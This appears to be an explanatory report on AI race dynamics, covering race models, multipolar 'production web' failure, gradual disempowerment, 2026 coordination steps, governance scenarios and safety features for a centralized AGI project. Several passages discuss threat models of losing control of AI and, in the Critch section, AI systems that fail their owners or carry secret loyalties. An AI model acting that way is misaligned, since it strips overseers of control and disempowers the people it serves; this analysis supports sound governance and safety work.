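Two hostile teams that both choose a safety level of 0.5 can each expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose total safety, each could expect 0.5, but a team that did so alone would usually lose the race. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If rivals received some of the winner's profits, they would lose less by coming second, which would have much the same effect as lower enmity.

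*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a catastrophe may not make countries slow down. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would do damage D to every country, whoever causes it. If winning the race is otherwise worth V and losing it is worth L, the winner can expect V − pD and the loser L − pD. Winning is therefore worth V − L more than losing, however large D is. This holds only if p is the same whatever a country does. If a country's restraint would also make its rival slow down, p would fall and D would affect the decision.

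*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could favour a moratorium. In its model, a government can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. For example, suppose that two equally matched countries face this choice, and that winning is worth 1 while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If both race, each can expect 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43. If only one races, it can expect 0.85.

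The outcome depends on how much the countries value a world in which both pause. If they value it at 0.6, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off pausing but each would do better still by cheating. If they value it at 0.9, they face a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to cheat and each races only if it expects the other to. A trust dilemma is much easier to solve because the two sides need reassurance rather than punishment.

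Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. Racing alone could provoke an attack, and the winner might lose control of its system. In the example, if these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 0.85 to 0.5, even countries that value a joint pause at only 0.6 would no longer want to break it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

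*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. It also predicts that a race would take time and money away from safety research and encourage secrecy.

Other models replace the single decisive moment with competition over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds, and teams that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) lets teams earn money along the way, in proportion to their speed. If the careless team is 1.5 times as fast, it takes 60% of the market in each round, while the careful team takes 40% and pays for its precautions. Competition can therefore put careful teams at a disadvantage long before anyone finishes the race. But the risk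 of a setback also gives each team a reason to be careful that it would not have if only the final disaster counted.

In *ai arms race*, a set of posts on LessWrong, readers of the original paper pointed out that the model also omits government regulators and treats safety only as a disadvantage to the developer, although an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. A company whose coding tool deletes customers' files will lose sales. This gives developers a commercial reason to prevent faults that customers notice, but a much weaker one to prevent a rare catastrophe.

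### Harm without a winner

In the race models, the danger comes from one team's AI. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, described a different outcome in his 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like". A multipolar world has several powerful actors, none of which dominates. In one of Critch's stories, companies use AI to automate routine management and then nearly all management. Companies that wait for human approval lose business to those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and boards and regulators find the resulting "production web" too complicated and too profitable to stop. Its industry eventually uses up resources people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen.

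No single company causes this. If one company stopped, competitors would take over its customers. Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, one that leads to much the same result whichever companies or machines carry it out.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the AI systems in the story must be failing their owners. A system that served a company's shareholders would warn them that they were losing control and help them negotiate a way out with other companies. This is a good objection if the owners can still make and enforce an agreement. If they can't, each owner may follow good advice from a system that serves their interests and still contribute to the disaster, just as fishing crews may keep fishing even when they can all see that the fishery is collapsing.

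*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. People have influence partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaced them in these roles, institutions could ignore them with little consequence. A general strike that stops 5% of a country's output, for example, gives workers far less bargaining power than one that stops 60%. This loss of influence could also spread between institutions, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their profits to lobby for laws that favoured automation.

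Critics reply that people would still have votes and property, and could use them to set rules before their influence faded. Loyal AI systems could also help them anticipate the problem. Both replies depend on timing, because voters are in a strong position only while the economy still needs them. Later, they would have to rely on governments to protect their rights even though those governments no longer needed their taxes. There is little direct evidence, because no country has yet automated most of its work. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of them pay less attention to their citizens, but Norway is a stable democracy, so losing one source of influence does not necessarily make a government unresponsive.

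Experts consider competition a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. They rated how much harm each risk would do if governments and companies added no new precautions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. Most of this harm has not happened, so the experts' agreement shows that the concern is widespread but not that it is correct.

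A single project would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment. It would remove the pressure to automate faster than a competitor, but its owners would have no more need for workers than competing companies would.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Developers and governments took several steps towards coordination in 2026, but the steps differed greatly in how firmly they committed anyone.

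| Step | Kind | What stops someone from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement | Only the chance that staff resign or refuse work |
| Amodei's proposals for pacing AI | Statement | Public embarrassment |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unilateral steps | Nothing, as each company can resume when it chooses |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary joint commitment | Political pressure |
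| US–China dialogue on AI | Talks | Nothing, as talks alone commit neither side |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding law | Fines, though the law does not limit the pace of development |

The letter may matter more than most statements because its signers work at the frontier labs. They cannot order a pause, but their employers would struggle to replace them if many refused to work on a particular model.

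A unilateral pause is a stronger signal because the developer gives something up. In the race model, it can also raise the risk of disaster. In one example, teams A and B know only their own capabilities, and A wins with a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% risk of disaster. If A switches to total safety and B does not change its behavior, B wins with a safety level of 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. This example overstates the danger of a short pause, since a company that is four months ahead can stop for a few weeks and still lead. It also leaves out the chance that a rival will pause too.

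*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a newer race model to the White House accord. In this model, the hurdle that decides whether developers race has three parts. Developers value an early reward more than a late one (discounting), each bears only part of the danger it creates, and one developer's gain is partly another's loss (the contest). A voluntary promise of better internal controls might make each AI model safer, but it would leave all three parts largely in place. A binding limit on speed would address the contest directly, since no developer could gain by going faster than the others.

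The paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed amount of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. In the race models it reviews, hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to maintain, because developers that have promised to slow down need information to check that the others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model have no agreement, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up.

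None of the steps in the table has yet created a coordinated project or an enforceable limit on the speed of development. But they show that some developers will slow down somewhat when no law requires it, which the simplest race models would not predict.

### Four scenarios and a joint regime

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it for a halt that might last decades. In the second, a US national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. In the third, called light-touch, private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. In the fourth, countries keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage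 one another's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or a bad regime, such as a permanent dictatorship. The table's ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. They work at MIRI, which wants a halt, and someone who thought AI was easier to control would rate the national project and the light-touch scenario less harshly. Barnett and Scher also rate each scenario as if it were working, though they list difficulty of implementation among the drawbacks of a halt. A halt that some countries secretly broke could be more dangerous than no halt at all.

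Barnett and Scher's case for building the off switch is stronger than their case for using it soon, because even someone who doubts that AI will escape human control might want a way to stop a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons. The sabotage scenario needs an awkward level of security, since projects must keep out criminals but let rival governments monitor and interfere with their work. Barnett and Scher don't think the light-touch scenario can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

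Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China deal, lies between a halt and a race. Each country moves nearly all its AI chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect, and the two jointly control the supply of new chips. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba keep training and selling models, but none may exceed a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan, AI would reach the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. The governments would then hold the ceiling there for about ten years, while AI systems in closely guarded data centres worked on making more powerful systems safe.

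The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it suits them. Its argument that China would agree is plausible, because a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. By the same logic, it is harder to see why the United States would give up its lead. American officials would have to fear an uncontrolled race more than they feared China, but Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, has stressed the risk of not being first.

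The deal would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, ran into trouble over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A's deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 54% chance of lasting 12 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 28%. The plan does not simply stop AI development, partly because its designers want to finish the safety work before the deal breaks down or cheap hardware makes it unenforceable.

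### One national project or several companies

A government that could not get an international deal might still merge its own country's projects. In the race model, this looks attractive because it leaves fewer teams. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change in practice and concludes, very tentatively, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

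Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete for money and promotion, and regulation could also slow companies that stay separate. Competition also encourages companies to look for faults in one another's systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. A merged project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes.

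A single project could increase or reduce the United States' lead over China. Pooling American chips might increase it, which would give the United States more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would bring progress forward by about a year, which suggests the possible size of the gain. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could offset some of the gain. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause while they were winning.

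Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it is a more valuable target and may attract attacks earlier. Forethought thinks the project's model weights would be harder to steal, especially for criminals, but less so for China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

Forethought's deciding consideration is the concentration of power. A single project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only much weaker ones. It would also work closely with the president, and fewer independent experts could check its systems for secret loyalties. A government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could cancel that requirement later. Competing companies would sell access more dependably, because they need the revenue.

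Katzke and Futerman reach a more confident conclusion about a race for superintelligence between states. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, but they identify three dangers. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The winner would have to control a system able to defeat the armies of great powers. Even if it succeeded, the few people in command would have enough power to end democracy at home. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to benefit. If it had a 70% chance of avoiding each one, given that it had avoided those before, its chance of avoiding them all would be about 34%.

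This argument works better against people who want a race because they expect a decisive advantage than against those who want a national project for better security or stricter safety rules. Katzke and Futerman may also be too optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But in 2026, the companies closest to the frontier train general-purpose models and sell them to millions of customers, so the civilian and the dangerous projects could be the same one.

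A project shared by several governments would avoid some of these problems, because no single president would control it and China might be a member. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option and includes a note with a plain-English draft treaty. In that note, Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, though it describes the series as work in progress that it mostly does not plan to continue. Someone whose main worry is who would hold the power can consistently oppose a single national project and support an international one.

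### Whether the race has a finish line

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that the race ends when one team builds it. Progress so far looks more like a series of product releases, in which rivals often catch up within months. A team that falls behind on one release keeps its staff, chips and customers, and can take the lead with a later one.

In a race with many rounds, developers can learn from small accidents, and governments can tighten the rules between one model and the next. They can also punish a company that breaks a promise, which is impossible in a race that happens only once. However, even after years of ordinary competition, an intelligence explosion could make the last few months resemble the single contest in the race model.

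Coming first would then have to bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this requires a very sudden leap in military power, since a gradual one would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. The new system would also have to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from retaliating, which is difficult because missile submarines are designed to survive a surprise attack. The United States could not use its four-year lead in nuclear weapons to stop the Soviet Union from catching up, although a superintelligence might give its developer a far greater advantage than a small stock of early atomic bombs.

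If transformative AI spread as gradually as the industrial revolution did, several countries could go through the change together, and there might be no winner. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point, which is why they limit their argument to superintelligence.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed specialists from the public and private sectors about outcomes like these. *Definitions for Conditions* lists three possible distributions of advanced AI: widely available through open-source networks, shared by leading companies in several countries, or confined to one laboratory or government programme. *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter* asks people to rate each possibility from very likely to very unlikely. Respondents were confident about a world with many AI agents and more uncertain about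 one with a single powerful agent. They were also more concerned about systems that seek influence or fail to pursue the goals people give them.

These results fit open competition better than a single winner, but they are weak evidence. Kilian recruited some participants through an online forum, so they were not a random sample of specialists. Some definitions were also confusing. For example, the option for AI that takes more than 50 years to arrive describes it as arriving before 2040. The survey's most useful feature for comparing the routes is its separate questions on how many developers there will be and whether they will cooperate, monopolise the technology or join an arms race. The distinction matters because several companies under strict shared rules could be safer than one project in a hurry.

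### Whether a single project would be careful

The definition of a coordinated project includes agreed precautions, but a real project could ignore them. It can put itself under time pressure even without a rival. NASA had no competitor to beat when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at a contractor had warned that the cold could damage the seals in the booster rockets, but managers went ahead under pressure to keep to the schedule, and all seven crew members died.

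A single project can also outlive its purpose. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and he left. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs an American project with problems like these in mind, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Its leaders would keep checking whether they were on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and would be prepared to abandon the race if they were not. They would also plan from the beginning what to do with AGI once they had it. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from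 training a new model. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

Technical teams would report to the leadership regularly, whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's rules required new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, these increases take about three, six and eight months. All three intervals would be too long if AI systems began to speed up research sharply, so the reports triggered by specific abilities would matter most.

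For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But faster reporting would not have saved Challenger's crew, because managers had already heard the engineers' warning the evening before the launch. The board's power to say no therefore matters more than the speed of the warning. Congress would have to grant that power before the project began, since a president who believed the country was about to win a race would have little reason to accept it later.
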